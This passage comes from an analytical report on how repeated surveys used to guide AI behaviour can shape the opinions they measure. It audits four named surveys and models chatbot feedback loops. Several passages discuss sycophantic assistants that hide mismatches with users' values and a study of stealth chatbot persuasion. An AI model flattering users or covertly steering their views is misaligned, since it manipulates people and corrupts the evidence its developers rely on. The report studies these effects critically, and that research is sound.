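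Researchers have also tried to identify the right rule by fitting models to the opinions of whole populations. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) fits a model to survey data on six ways of producing electricity. In the model, people exchange arguments and more readily accept those that support what they already think. The model reproduced the surveyed distributions best when peers and random outside information had about equal influence. It did so without a confidence bound, so lasting disagreement in a survey does not show that people ignore opinions far from their own.

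None of these experiments found a sharp cut-off. Their results support either a shift roughly proportional to distance or a gradual decline, but none of the experiments that varied the distance used a published poll. Rothschild and Malhotra's results cannot isolate the effect of distance, because people with extreme opinions were also further from most of the poll results. A person at 50 was never more than 30 points from the figure shown, while a person at 100 could be 80 points away. The weak response at the ends of the scale could therefore reflect either strong convictions or distance.

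### Rough values for the models

The best available estimate of β is 0.14 for people who see a result just before they answer, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.21. For people without settled views it may be about 0.3. Both figures come from a single experiment with 234 people and three policies.

Only part of the public sees a published result, which lowers the average weight people give it. If a tenth of people see the figure and respond with a β of 0.14, the average poll weight is 0.014. In the DeGroot model, the differences between people would then take about 50 waves to halve, or more than eight years of surveys every other month. For the average weight to reach the 0.05 used in the earlier examples, more than a third of the public would have to notice each result. The average would be closer to 0.14 in a panel whose members see the previous result in the questionnaire.

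The average also doesn't show who moves. If about a third of people respond to the figure they see, as in Study 2 by Takács and colleagues, an average of 0.14 means those people move roughly two-fifths of the way to it. If different people respond at each wave, opinions converge much as they do in the linear model. But if the same two-thirds ignore every result, their disagreements last however long the survey continues.

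An experiment with one exposure cannot determine the effect of repeated exposure. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a person's openness a limits the effect of the poll, so such an experiment measures a × β and cannot separate a from β. The same measured effect of 0.14 is therefore compatible with very different long-run outcomes, even if people see an unchanging figure at every wave and nobody influences anyone else.

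| Openness a | Poll weight β that gives the measured effect | Share of the distance to the figure covered in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 100 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 40 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 21 per cent |

There is some evidence for anchoring. Takács and colleagues showed participants a second message from the same person and found that it caused smaller shifts than the first, and much smaller ones in Study 2. Starnini and colleagues cite work on the European Social Survey by Gestefeld and others, who found that distributions of opinion vary less from year to year than between countries or topics. If people had no anchor and everyone noticed polls, differences of opinion should have shrunk much faster. But low attention to polls could also explain the stability, as could new disagreements replacing old ones. Keijzer and colleagues found some evidence against anchoring,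 since the effect of their arguments had not faded a week later, though the follow-up had only 124 responses.

The data constrain the poll range ε_p only loosely. Using the point where influence vanished in the first study by Keijzer and colleagues as a cut-off gives about 80 points, or 73 a week later. Changing the estimated effect of distance by one standard deviation moves that point either to 51 or past the end of the scale. The Groningen data suggest no limit. Plausible values of ε_p therefore run from about 50 points to unlimited, assuming that people treat a poll as they treat another person's opinion or argument. Respondents who distrust the pollster could have a much narrower range.

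These values make some of the modelled outcomes less likely. In the example with 70 per cent of people at 20 and 30 per cent at 80, an accurate poll moved the mean by seven points only because the minority ignored it at first, which would not happen with a poll range of 50. If influence declines gradually with distance, as it did in the first study by Keijzer and colleagues, the minority still responds, but less strongly than the majority. With their fitted curve in place of the cut-off, the mean rises from 38 to about 40.6 before the camps merge. An accurate poll can therefore shift the average without a cut-off, but by less than in the earlier example.

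There is little support for the example in which a minority moved away from the published mean and raised it to 59, because it assumed that people move away from a mean 40 or more points from their own answer. A biased poll could still cause slow drift. If the published figure is always two points too high, the measured effect of 0.14 would eventually shift the mean by about 1.4 points at an openness of 0.8 and by about half a point at 0.5.

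Publication could explain the developer's rise from 60 to 64 if people had previously guessed that others' answers were lower. The linear model with equal influence rules this out when the published average is accurate, but it ignores such earlier guesses. If people were already influenced by a guess and now replace it with the published figure, the average shifts by β times the gap between the two. With a β of 0.14, a four-point rise requires an average guess of about 30 before publication, and everyone must have read the published figure of 60. If few people have settled views and β is 0.3, an average guess of about 47 would be enough. Individual guesses often miss by that much, but the average guess would also have to be that far below 60.

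## Checking the surveys used to guide AI behaviour

The experiments above measured reactivity in surveys on subjects other than AI. The organisations that survey people about AI have not reported comparable tests, but they have described their methods in enough detail to show where reactivity could arise. Five things matter for each survey: whether people take part more than once, what they see of others' answers before or while giving their own, what the organisers publish between waves, whether the results change a model, and whether anyone tested for reactivity.

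### The four surveys

In 2023, Anthropic and CIP invited American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 people took part, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this requirement had attracted more spam. They used Polis, where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

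For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how a chatbot should handle sensitive requests. Each person saw 5 to 20 invented requests, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices and rated criteria that a good answer might meet. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into a public data set for scoring models' answers.

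Global Dialogues is a repeated survey that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs with the recruitment company Prolific and with Remesh, whose software has participants answer questions and then evaluate one another's responses. Each of the first seven rounds drew between 971 and 1,280 participants (Hadfield and Konya, 2026, *The Global Representativeness Index*). In the eighth round, in 2026, 1,041 people from 64 countries considered how to share the wealth that AI creates (CIP, *Built on Shared Knowledge*). On the project's launch page, *Global Dialogues*, CIP promises to include a set of benchmark questions in every round, alongside questions about specific decisions and questions from partner organisations.

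The fourth survey is Dutch and has no link to an AI developer. AlgoSoc, a research programme on public values and automated decisions, surveyed about 4,000 people in each of five waves between March 2024 and May 2026. One question in AlgoSoc's *Values* asks people to pick the five most important values for automated decision-making systems. Others ask whether more automated decisions in the news media, the courts and healthcare would be useful, risky or fairer. These questions are less specific than one about what a chatbot should say about assisted dying, but AlgoSoc puts them to a panel whose recruitment is well documented.

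### Who takes part more than once

Anthropic and CIP ran their exercise only once, so panel conditioning from an earlier wave could not have affected it. OpenAI's study also began as a single round, but 685 of its roughly 1,000 participants returned for a follow-up.

AlgoSoc is designed to survey the same people repeatedly. The data record for its first wave, *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society Longitudinal Panel Survey* (2024), describes six planned waves after a preliminary screening survey. If the screening survey asked about AI, respondents had already answered questions on the subject before the first wave in March 2024.

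The respondents belong to the LISS panel, which recruits Dutch households at random from the population register. According to the LISS panel's *The panel*, its roughly 7,500 members fill in paid questionnaires every month. They therefore practised on other questionnaires during the nine months between AlgoSoc's first and second waves. This practice could teach them to save effort, but the German pandemic experiment suggests that it would probably prompt less thought about automated decisions than AlgoSoc's own questions.

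The LISS panel draws a fresh sample every two years to replace people who leave. If AlgoSoc invites some of these newer members, it can compare their first answers with those of people who have answered the same questions several times, though it would still have to account for dropout.

It is unclear whether people can take part in the Global Dialogues more than once. Hadfield and Konya call it a longitudinal survey, but they mean that it has repeated rounds and don't say whether participants can return. Writing for Prolific, Banks (2025) describes the recruitment in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*. In regions where participants were hard to reach, places went to the first applicants from any country in the region. When too few people from a group took part, Prolific advertised the study to that group again and sometimes messaged people directly.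 Some people would probably return under these methods unless CIP or Prolific excluded earlier participants, and Banks mentions no such rule.

The seven rounds add up to 7,522 participations, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports "more than 6,000 people". If that phrase counts different individuals, up to about 1,500 participations could have been repeats, or roughly a quarter of all participations after the first round. But "more than 6,000" may just be a cautious round number.

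Suppose a quarter of the participants in a round had taken part before, and conditioning had moved their answers by five to eight points, as in the significant results of the German experiment. The average for the whole round would be off by one to two points. The error could be larger in regions where Prolific has few members and the same people are more likely to reappear, so regional trends would be less trustworthy than the global one.

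### What people see before they answer

Polis shows participants one statement at a time, with three buttons and a count of the statements that remain. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes this display. Voters can infer from a statement that somebody thought it worth proposing, but not how many people agree with it. Once people have voted, the platform sorts them into groups with similar opinions and shows them a summary.

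Anthropic and CIP used a modified version of Polis. The screenshot captions and descriptions in Huang and colleagues' paper mention instructions and a voting box, but no vote tallies or map of the opinion groups. Participants therefore probably voted without seeing results, though the captions and descriptions may leave out some of what was on the page.

Even the number of statements remaining can influence behaviour. Gelauff found that people vote on more statements when the number left seems manageable than when many remain. Although this affects how much people answer rather than what they answer, it changes whose opinions the result reflects, because someone who stops after 30 votes has less say than someone who continues to 100.

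Participants in the 2023 exercise could also see 21 "seed" statements from the organisers, Anthropic and CIP, who included them because people in trials without seeds had often been confused and proposed things outside the scope. Seven of the seeds came from principles Anthropic already used to train its models. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the researchers also required people to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, or to vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. The first participant therefore had to vote on all 21 seeds before writing anything.

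Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds materially changed the outcome, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds. The numbers support them on direct exposure. Someone who arrived when all 275 statements were available and saw 30 at random would have seen only about two seeds.

However, seeds can also influence people who never see them. The earliest participants read little except seeds before writing their own statements, and later participants read those statements before writing theirs. In Lee and Kim's model, live tallies give early votes a similarly lasting influence. According to Gelauff, organisers can also set Polis to show seeds before other statements. If Anthropic and CIP used that setting, later voters would also have been more likely to see the seeds.

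At least nine of the 21 seeds appear among the 75 final principles in the same or nearly the same words, including those against endorsing torture, saying racist or sexist things and threatening humanity. Five of these nine had come from Anthropic's existing principles. Huang and colleagues found that about half of the concepts in the public's principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, so part of this overlap came from the seeds.

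The seeds more plausibly influenced which subjects came up than what participants thought about them. Few people asked to write a rule for a chatbot would think of torture, but most presumably oppose it whether or not a survey mentions it. The researchers had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, and none of those made it into the final list in its original form, so participants did not simply approve whatever they were given. Starting a second group of participants with different seeds would have shown how much the final principles depended on the seeds.

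OpenAI showed its participants less of what others thought. For each request, participants ranked the four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). They could also write their own criteria, but OpenAI did not show these to anyone else, so ideas could not spread from one participant to the next as they could on Polis.

The ready-made criteria could still influence everyone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria "may anchor responses" or miss concerns that matter to participants. Someone who would have written a criterion about accuracy may write one about balance after rating "present arguments for and against". People ranked the answers to each request before seeing its criteria, so the criteria could not affect that ranking, but they could affect later ones. Participants had rated 114 ready-made criteria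 by the time they reached the twentieth request.

The scoring rule can increase the influence of the ready-made criteria. In the full version of CoVal, a criterion's contribution to the score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average that only its author rated. The weighting is a sensible precaution against odd individual suggestions, but it also favours the criteria OpenAI thought to ask about.

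Participants in the Global Dialogues see more of one another's views than participants in the other surveys do. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) explains how the software worked in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants answer an open question, vote on whether they agree with others' responses, and choose between pairs of responses. In a live session, each person then sees what share of all participants agree with their own response, along with a representative selection of the group's responses. A typical dialogue has about ten such questions.

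Banks describes the Global Dialogues as 30-minute live sessions on the same platform, but not the screen participants see. They probably get this feedback too. If they do, the publication effect can arise within a single session. People write their first response before they see anyone else's, but by the last of ten questions they have been shown nine times how popular their views are. Someone who repeatedly sees that only a fifth of the group agrees with them may start to write more cautiously.

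The reported shares are also partly estimates. Participants don't have time to vote on hundreds of responses, so the software predicts the missing votes from the ones people did cast. If the predictions are biased towards popular views, participants who see the resulting figures are in effect reading an inaccurate poll.

The benchmark questions matter most for tracking opinion, and whether this feedback can affect the answers depends on when in a session CIP asks the questions. Participants who answer them at the start have not yet seen any of the session's results. If the questions come at the end, the preceding discussion could influence the answers, and that influence could vary between rounds because the topic changes.

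This software is partly meant to let participants influence one another. Konya and colleagues say that the voting step exists to collect data and to expose people to others' views. An earlier policy project on Remesh, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), went further by first teaching participants about the issue and later having them reflect on representative opinions. Organisers may hope that participants change their minds during such a session, but if they do, the results describe what people think after a discussion and can't be read as what the public thought beforehand.

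AlgoSoc's respondents fill in an ordinary online questionnaire, and nothing in the descriptions of the survey suggests that it shows them other people's answers.

### What the organisers publish between waves

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) publishes findings and open data for every round while the series is still running. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which appeared after four rounds, reported that people trust only family doctors and public research institutions more than their AI chatbots. In September 2025, with more rounds to come, Banks reported further findings on Prolific's website, where future participants may have been more likely than the general public to see them. CIP also promised a reader an update that would follow its trust questions across all rounds.

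One pair of results from the Global Dialogues closely resembles the developer's rise from 60 to 64. In CIP's 2025 index, 55 per cent of participants expected AI to make good jobs less available. In the eighth round, 60 per cent did, on what appears to be the same question. AI may have given people more reason to worry about work in the meantime. But CIP had also published the 55 per cent figure, some participants may have answered the question before, and the eighth round was about jobs and wealth. CIP asked participants, for instance, whether they knew anyone who had lost a job to automation. If that question came before the one about good jobs, it could have made job losses seem more likely.

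The five-point difference could also be due to chance. Hadfield and Konya calculate that once researchers weight a typical round to match the world's population by country, gender and age, its roughly 1,000 answers are only as informative as 189 from a simple random sample. At that precision, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about ten points.

Another result barely changed. In the 2025 index, 37 per cent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and 38 per cent gave a similar answer in the eighth round. This is mildly reassuring, although a steady result does not rule out reactivity.

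AlgoSoc also publishes its results between waves. The University of Amsterdam's *70% of Dutch people don't use generative AI* (2024) publicised the first wave in May 2024, seven months before the second, and invited readers to look up what different age groups think. AlgoSoc's website now shows results for each wave and lets visitors filter them by age, gender, education and political leaning.

Someone on the political left can therefore find out what others on the left consider important. This resembles the most divisive format in the bounded-confidence examples, which showed each reader the position of the nearest large camp. Any such effect from the Dutch website depends on how many people visit it and whether they respond to what they find. AlgoSoc has published no evidence on either point, and a specialist website probably reaches only a small part of the public.

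OpenAI published its first findings in August 2025, including that participants largely agreed with its existing rules. The *CoVal* post does not date the follow-up survey, so it is unclear whether returning participants could have read these findings first. Anthropic and CIP ran no second wave that their results could have influenced.

### How the answers reach a model

The 2023 exercise had the most direct effect on a model. The researchers turned the selected statements into instructions of the form "Choose the response that is most respectful", and used them to train a research model. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The two performed about equally well in tests of mathematics and language, but the model trained on the public's statements showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also seemed more likely to decline to give political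 opinions, probably because participants had asked for objectivity.

A small shift in the votes could have decided whether a rule reached the model. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that would agree with it and multiplying the two shares. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's principles contained, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 85 per cent agreement in both groups would score 0.7225 and just miss the cut-off, while one with 86 per cent would score 0.74 and become a rule.

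A reactivity effect of a single point could therefore have changed which statements near the cut-off became rules, but only if it affected some statements more than others. If the survey had made people slightly more agreeable about everything, the ranking and the list of rules would have stayed much the same.

OpenAI took several steps before changing its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It asked an AI model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model then drafted changes to the Model Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

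Such a review makes it less likely that a shift of a few points will directly change a model's behaviour, because reviewers weigh it against safety and practical concerns. But OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, so they had no chance to say whether the ready-made criteria had steered them towards reasons that were not really their own.

The Global Dialogues influence models less directly. Agnew describes early work using the answers to test "digital twins", AI systems that simulate how people would respond. If repeated questioning had changed the participants, a twin could pass this test by reproducing their changed answers. Banks adds that AI companies use the data to check how well their models match public values, but names no model that changed as a result. CIP also invites organisations to join as "committed audiences". OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety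 institute did so for an earlier series of public consultations, promising to take the results into account. AlgoSoc wants its research to inform the governance of automated systems, but does not describe using the survey to train a model.

None of the four projects therefore fully matches the developer's example. OpenAI surveyed some of the same people again and revised its rules, but the second survey tested a scoring method and did not track opinion. CIP repeats its questions and publishes the results, but has not documented a change to a model between rounds.

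### The closest thing to a test

The only direct comparison between returning and new participants comes from the follow-up to OpenAI's study. Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria people had written and rated could predict which answers people would prefer. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries, and used 140 of the original requests. For each request, participants ranked three answers: the top answer from the first study, a version rewritten to meet some of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

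The researchers scored every answer against the criteria and checked how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair. Both groups did so a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This suggests that taking part in the first study did not give the returning participants wholly different standards. If rating and writing criteria had made them especially attached to those criteria, their choices would probably have fit the scores clearly better than the newcomers' did.

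But two groups can agree with the scores at similar rates and still have different preferences. Suppose each group chooses between the answers in the same ten pairs and prefers the higher-scoring answer in six of them. Their preferences are identical if they depart from the scores on the same four pairs, but they disagree with each other on eight of the ten if none of those pairs overlap. The first study could therefore have affected participants' preferences without changing how often they agreed with the scores.

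The groups also differed in ways unrelated to earlier participation. The newcomers came from a wider range of countries, and roughly a third of the original participants did not return. People who enjoyed judging chatbot answers or found the criteria sensible may have been more willing to come back.

The returning participants' own ratings had helped produce the scores, which should have raised their agreement even without any conditioning. If the first study also had an effect that lowered agreement, it could have offset this advantage and left the two groups looking alike. Hitzig and colleagues also gave returning participants only requests they had already seen, along with an answer they had already ranked, so the participants' choices may partly reflect memory.

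The study set out to check whether the scores held up for new answers and new people, so these are not flaws in it. A test of reactivity would compare how the two groups ranked the same answers, and the groups would need to be alike apart from their earlier participation. OpenAI lists as a limitation that its methods do not yet capture how principles "shift over time".

In the sources considered here, the other three projects report no test of panel conditioning or the publication effect. The table shows what each survey's documentation establishes.

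| Survey | Do people return? | What do they see of others' answers? | What appears between waves? | Does the result change a model? | Did anyone test for reactivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | No, there was one round | Statements by organisers and participants; no tallies mentioned | Not applicable | Yes, a research model | No test reported |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study and CoVal (2025–2026) | Yes, 685 people in the follow-up | No participants' criteria, only ready-made ones | Findings from August 2025, possibly before the follow-up | Indirectly, through changes to the Model Spec | No, but the follow-up compared how well new and returning participants agreed with the scores |
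| Global Dialogues (eight rounds to 2026) | Not documented | Others' responses, and probably the share who agree with one's own | Findings, indices and open data | Used to evaluate models; no change documented | No test reported |
| AlgoSoc monitor (2024–2026) | Yes, by design | Nothing documented | Results by wave and by social group | No use in training documented | No test reported |

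## When the AI shaped by the answers influences the next answers

Even a developer who publishes no results and recruits a fresh sample for every wave can influence later answers through the chatbot. The developer uses survey answers to set how the chatbot behaves, people who use it shift their views towards the ones it expresses, and the next survey records the shift as public opinion. The chatbot itself could cause the rise from 60 to 64, and the developer would then make it even more forthcoming. Fresh samples don't prevent this, because new respondents use chatbots too.

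### Assistants that hold people to their old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, model a related loop in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a record of its user's values. In slightly changed notation, a person's values v develop as follows:

v(t+1) = v(t) + random change + s[c(t) − v(t)] + k[m(t) − v(t)] + w[e(t) − v(t)].

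The random change represents people trying out new ideas. The s term moves people towards c, the average of their contacts, as in the DeGroot model. The k term moves them towards m, the assistant's record of their values. The w term moves them towards e, the values that would serve them best under current conditions, which change as a population ages, for example, or a technology spreads. Meanwhile, the assistant updates its record at rate r:

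m(t+1) = m(t) + r[v(t) − m(t)].

The record works like the anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that it slowly follows the person instead of staying at their first opinion. Tomašev and colleagues call k "alignment strength". They assume that people trust an assistant more if it sticks closely to its record of their values, and that this trust gives the assistant influence over them.

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with assistants. When conditions drifted steadily, a larger k left people further behind. For a single user and assistant, they proved that any constant k above zero adds to this lag. After a sudden change in conditions, people also took longer to adapt, especially when k was above 0.25 and r below 0.1. They call this value lock-in, because the assistant keeps drawing people back to values that no longer suit their circumstances.

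In the basic model, the lock-in is only slow adaptation, since the same paper proves that the effect of any single shock eventually dies out. With the default rates (w = 0.05 and r = 0.1), the remaining gap in the slow part of the recovery halves every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 steps at k = 0.1 and every 89 steps at k = 0.5. One simulated population with k = 0.5 still looked trapped when the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, but it may only have needed more time.

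People in the model have little reason to stop using an outdated assistant, because their use depends on how well its record matches their own values. The two can match closely even when both lag far behind current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant, which tells users what they want to hear, makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch.

In the model, movement towards e counts as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, since an assistant that holds people to their old values could also protect them from a harmful shift, such as the erosion of human rights. They did not fit the model to data.

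### One shared chatbot refitted to every survey

A chatbot trained on survey answers has one set of values for all its users. Tomašev and colleagues model the closest case in an appendix, where a developer chooses fixed values that pull everyone towards the same point. Refitting those values to a repeated survey extends their model, and the numbers below are illustrative.

Let V be the public's average answer, M the value stored in the chatbot, and E the average that conditions would produce in the long run if they stopped changing and the chatbot had no influence. E rises by u points per wave. Conversation between people drops out, because Tomašev and colleagues prove that mutual influence leaves the average unchanged when everyone faces the same conditions. That leaves

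V(t+1) = V(t) + w[E(t) − V(t)] + k[M(t) − V(t)],

M(t+1) = M(t) + r[V(t) − M(t)].

Eventually all three rise by u points per wave. For M to do so, r(V − M) must equal u, so the chatbot trails the public by u/r. For V to do so, w(E − V) − k(V − M) must equal u. Substituting u/r for V − M gives the public's lag behind conditions:

E − V = (u/w)(1 + k/r).

With u = 0.5, w = 0.1, k = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the lag is 7.5 points, compared with 5 points without AI influence. The survey average rises by half a point per wave in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the difference. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the AI's influence and updating its record faster whenever people fall behind conditions. A developer who tried this would need an estimate of E, but the survey measures only V.

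Refitting the chatbot more often shortens the lag, because the chatbot slows changes in people's views only to the extent that its stored value is behind them. The table shows this for three refit rates. At r = 1, the developer replaces the stored value with the latest average at every wave.

| Refit rate r | Chatbot behind the public | Public behind conditions | Differences between people, compared with no AI influence |
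|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 points | 15 points | Half as large |
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 7.5 points | Half as large |
| 1 | 0.5 points | 5.5 points | Half as large |

The last column applies when people differ because their circumstances do. A shared chatbot pulls them all towards one value, which shrinks their differences to w/(w + k) of what they would be without it. This fraction doesn't depend on the refit rate, so even a chatbot that always matches the latest average makes people more alike.

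Conditions can also change more slowly if institutions adapt to what people value. Suppose outside forces still push E up by 0.5 points per wave, but E also moves a tenth of the way towards V. Without AI influence, everything rises by 0.25 points per wave, but with k = 0.1 and r = 0.2, it rises by only 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

### Why a close match between survey and chatbot proves little

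When the chatbot's values closely match the latest survey, the public may have moved towards the chatbot, so a developer can't tell from the match alone whether the chatbot follows the public.

Suppose steady conditions alone would keep the public's average at 60, but imperfect training makes the chatbot always express a value b points above the one stored in it. Refitting sets the stored value to the public's average, so the chatbot expresses a value b points above that average. The two pulls on the public balance when its average is kb/w points above 60. With b = 2 and k = w = 0.1, once the public has settled, the survey average is 62 at every wave and the stored value matches it exactly.

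The refit rate has no effect on this final shift, but refitting can make the shift larger than it would be if the chatbot were left alone. If the developer had fitted it only once, to the original 60, it would always have expressed 62, and the public would have settled at 61. With refitting, the developer treats that extra point as public opinion and builds it into the next version, which raises the average further.

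Some questions about chatbots may have few outside influences to bring opinion back. If w = 0, people start at 60 and the chatbot starts at 80, the two meet at

(60r + 80k)/(r + k).

With k = 0.1, the result is about 67 at r = 0.2 and about 62 at r = 1. Faster refitting keeps the result closer to the public's first answer. In both cases the survey result and the chatbot's value end up matching exactly, and a developer who saw only the later waves could not tell how much of the result came from the chatbot's starting value.

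### When the same evidence returns as new evidence

People may also become more certain because the chatbot repeats their own views to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this, in which people and AI systems repeatedly measure an unknown quantity with some random error. Each combines their own measurements with others' beliefs, giving more weight to beliefs whose holders are more certain and more trusted. None of them accounts for the possibility that others' beliefs already include their own evidence.

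A table W records how much each participant trusts every other participant. Its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, shows whether evidence grows or fades as it circulates. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually learns the true value if the spectral radius is below 1. If it is above 1, at least one participant has no chance of learning the true value, and if W is also invertible, no participant has any chance.

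They apply this to one AI system and N − 1 people who talk only to it. The AI gives each person's belief a trust of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a trust of λ₂. False beliefs become locked in when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.2, the left side is 4. A piece of evidence then counts four times as much after it passes from the people to the AI and back, and sixteen times as much after a second round trip. New measurements add too little to offset this growth, so people become certain of roughly what the earliest measurements indicated.

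The threshold is easy to cross here because the AI adds up everyone's evidence. If it instead treated the survey answers of 1,000 people, taken together, as no more informative than one person's belief (λ₁ = 0.001), lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The theorem concerns questions with a true answer. On questions of value, the comparable risk is that people become surer of a view without having considered it further.

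Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this feedback in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model version changes that they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

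This is weak evidence for the loop. People may discuss a narrower range of concepts because they are using the chatbot for different tasks, and a new version differs from the old one in more ways than the age of its training data. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, say they aren't certain why variety fell, and recommend randomised experiments.

One possible remedy is to track where each report came from. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve was open. Each prompt contained several reports, each labelled as a new observation or a repeat of an old one. The training taught the models to change their estimates after a new report but not after a repeated one. After eight repetitions, their estimates had drifted 89 to 91 per cent less than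 those of models trained only to give the right probabilities. Their responses to new evidence also became more accurate, so they had not simply learned to ignore reports.

The method also worked in a simulated feedback loop, but the experiments had no human participants and the models received the history of every report. Surveys lack that history, and respondents rarely know how much of their opinion came from a chatbot. Someone who has thought through a chatbot's argument and accepted it is also doing more than repeating an earlier report.

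### How far chatbots move opinions

The research model that Anthropic and CIP trained on the public's principles in 2023 provides direct but limited support for the first link, from survey to model. Many people also use AI regularly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using it daily. But these figures don't show how often people encounter the behaviour that a survey has changed.

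Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both exposure and influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. One version argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that version had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single, openly persuasive conversation. With the developer's standard deviation of 25 points, those effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

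The effect was small partly because people had little exposure to the subject. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to that version never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Chatbot persuasion could have explained the developer's four-point rise only if nearly half the public had held a conversation as effective as the openly persuasive one shortly before the second wave.

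The results may understate how much a chatbot influences opinions about chatbots. A rule about tone or frankness affects most conversations, whereas a rule about assisted dying affects few. Some evidence suggests that using AI changes what people want from it. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants in *Tailored to you* rated a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions, though panel conditioning could account for some of that change because they rated it repeatedly.

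The most relevant study for value surveys is *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026). They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. Some proposals were about chatbots, including whether they should seem human and what perspectives they should offer. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, where a representative sample answers questions, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups and with experts, and answers again.

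About 44 per cent of the people who discussed the proposals with a model said the discussion had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 13 points out of 100 on the chatbot proposals and 9 points on other policies. Both averages count movement in either direction and include random variation, so they overstate the models' influence. The average shifts tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, while the control group showed no such pattern. The models therefore seem to have influenced people partly as informed discussion does, although Hewitt and colleagues caution that the underlying processes may differ. A developer would still be wrong to assume that such a shift occurred independently of AI.

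The six models had similar effects, so people who use a competitor's chatbot may not be an unaffected comparison group. The conversations did not bring people's answers closer together, although the shared-chatbot model predicts that they would. The standard deviation of answers rose by about one point out of 100, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. If chatbots mostly agree with their users, the original model of personal assistants may describe them better than the shared-chatbot extension.

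A model can influence people's opinions even if developers don't instruct it to persuade. The models in *DeliberationBench* did so, and *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found the same effect in spoken conversations.

### Whether the shifts last until the next wave

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Conversations with AI about British policy issues typically moved opinions by 12.9 points out of 100 immediately afterwards, and 1.9 points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3) remained five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 over the same period, which was not distinguishable from zero.

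Effects also lasted in studies with shorter follow-ups. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Two studies of moral judgement found effects after two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), about 120 people talked to a model that favoured either moral duties or good consequences, and they still leaned towards its principles at the follow-up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar result, but with only about 50 participants.

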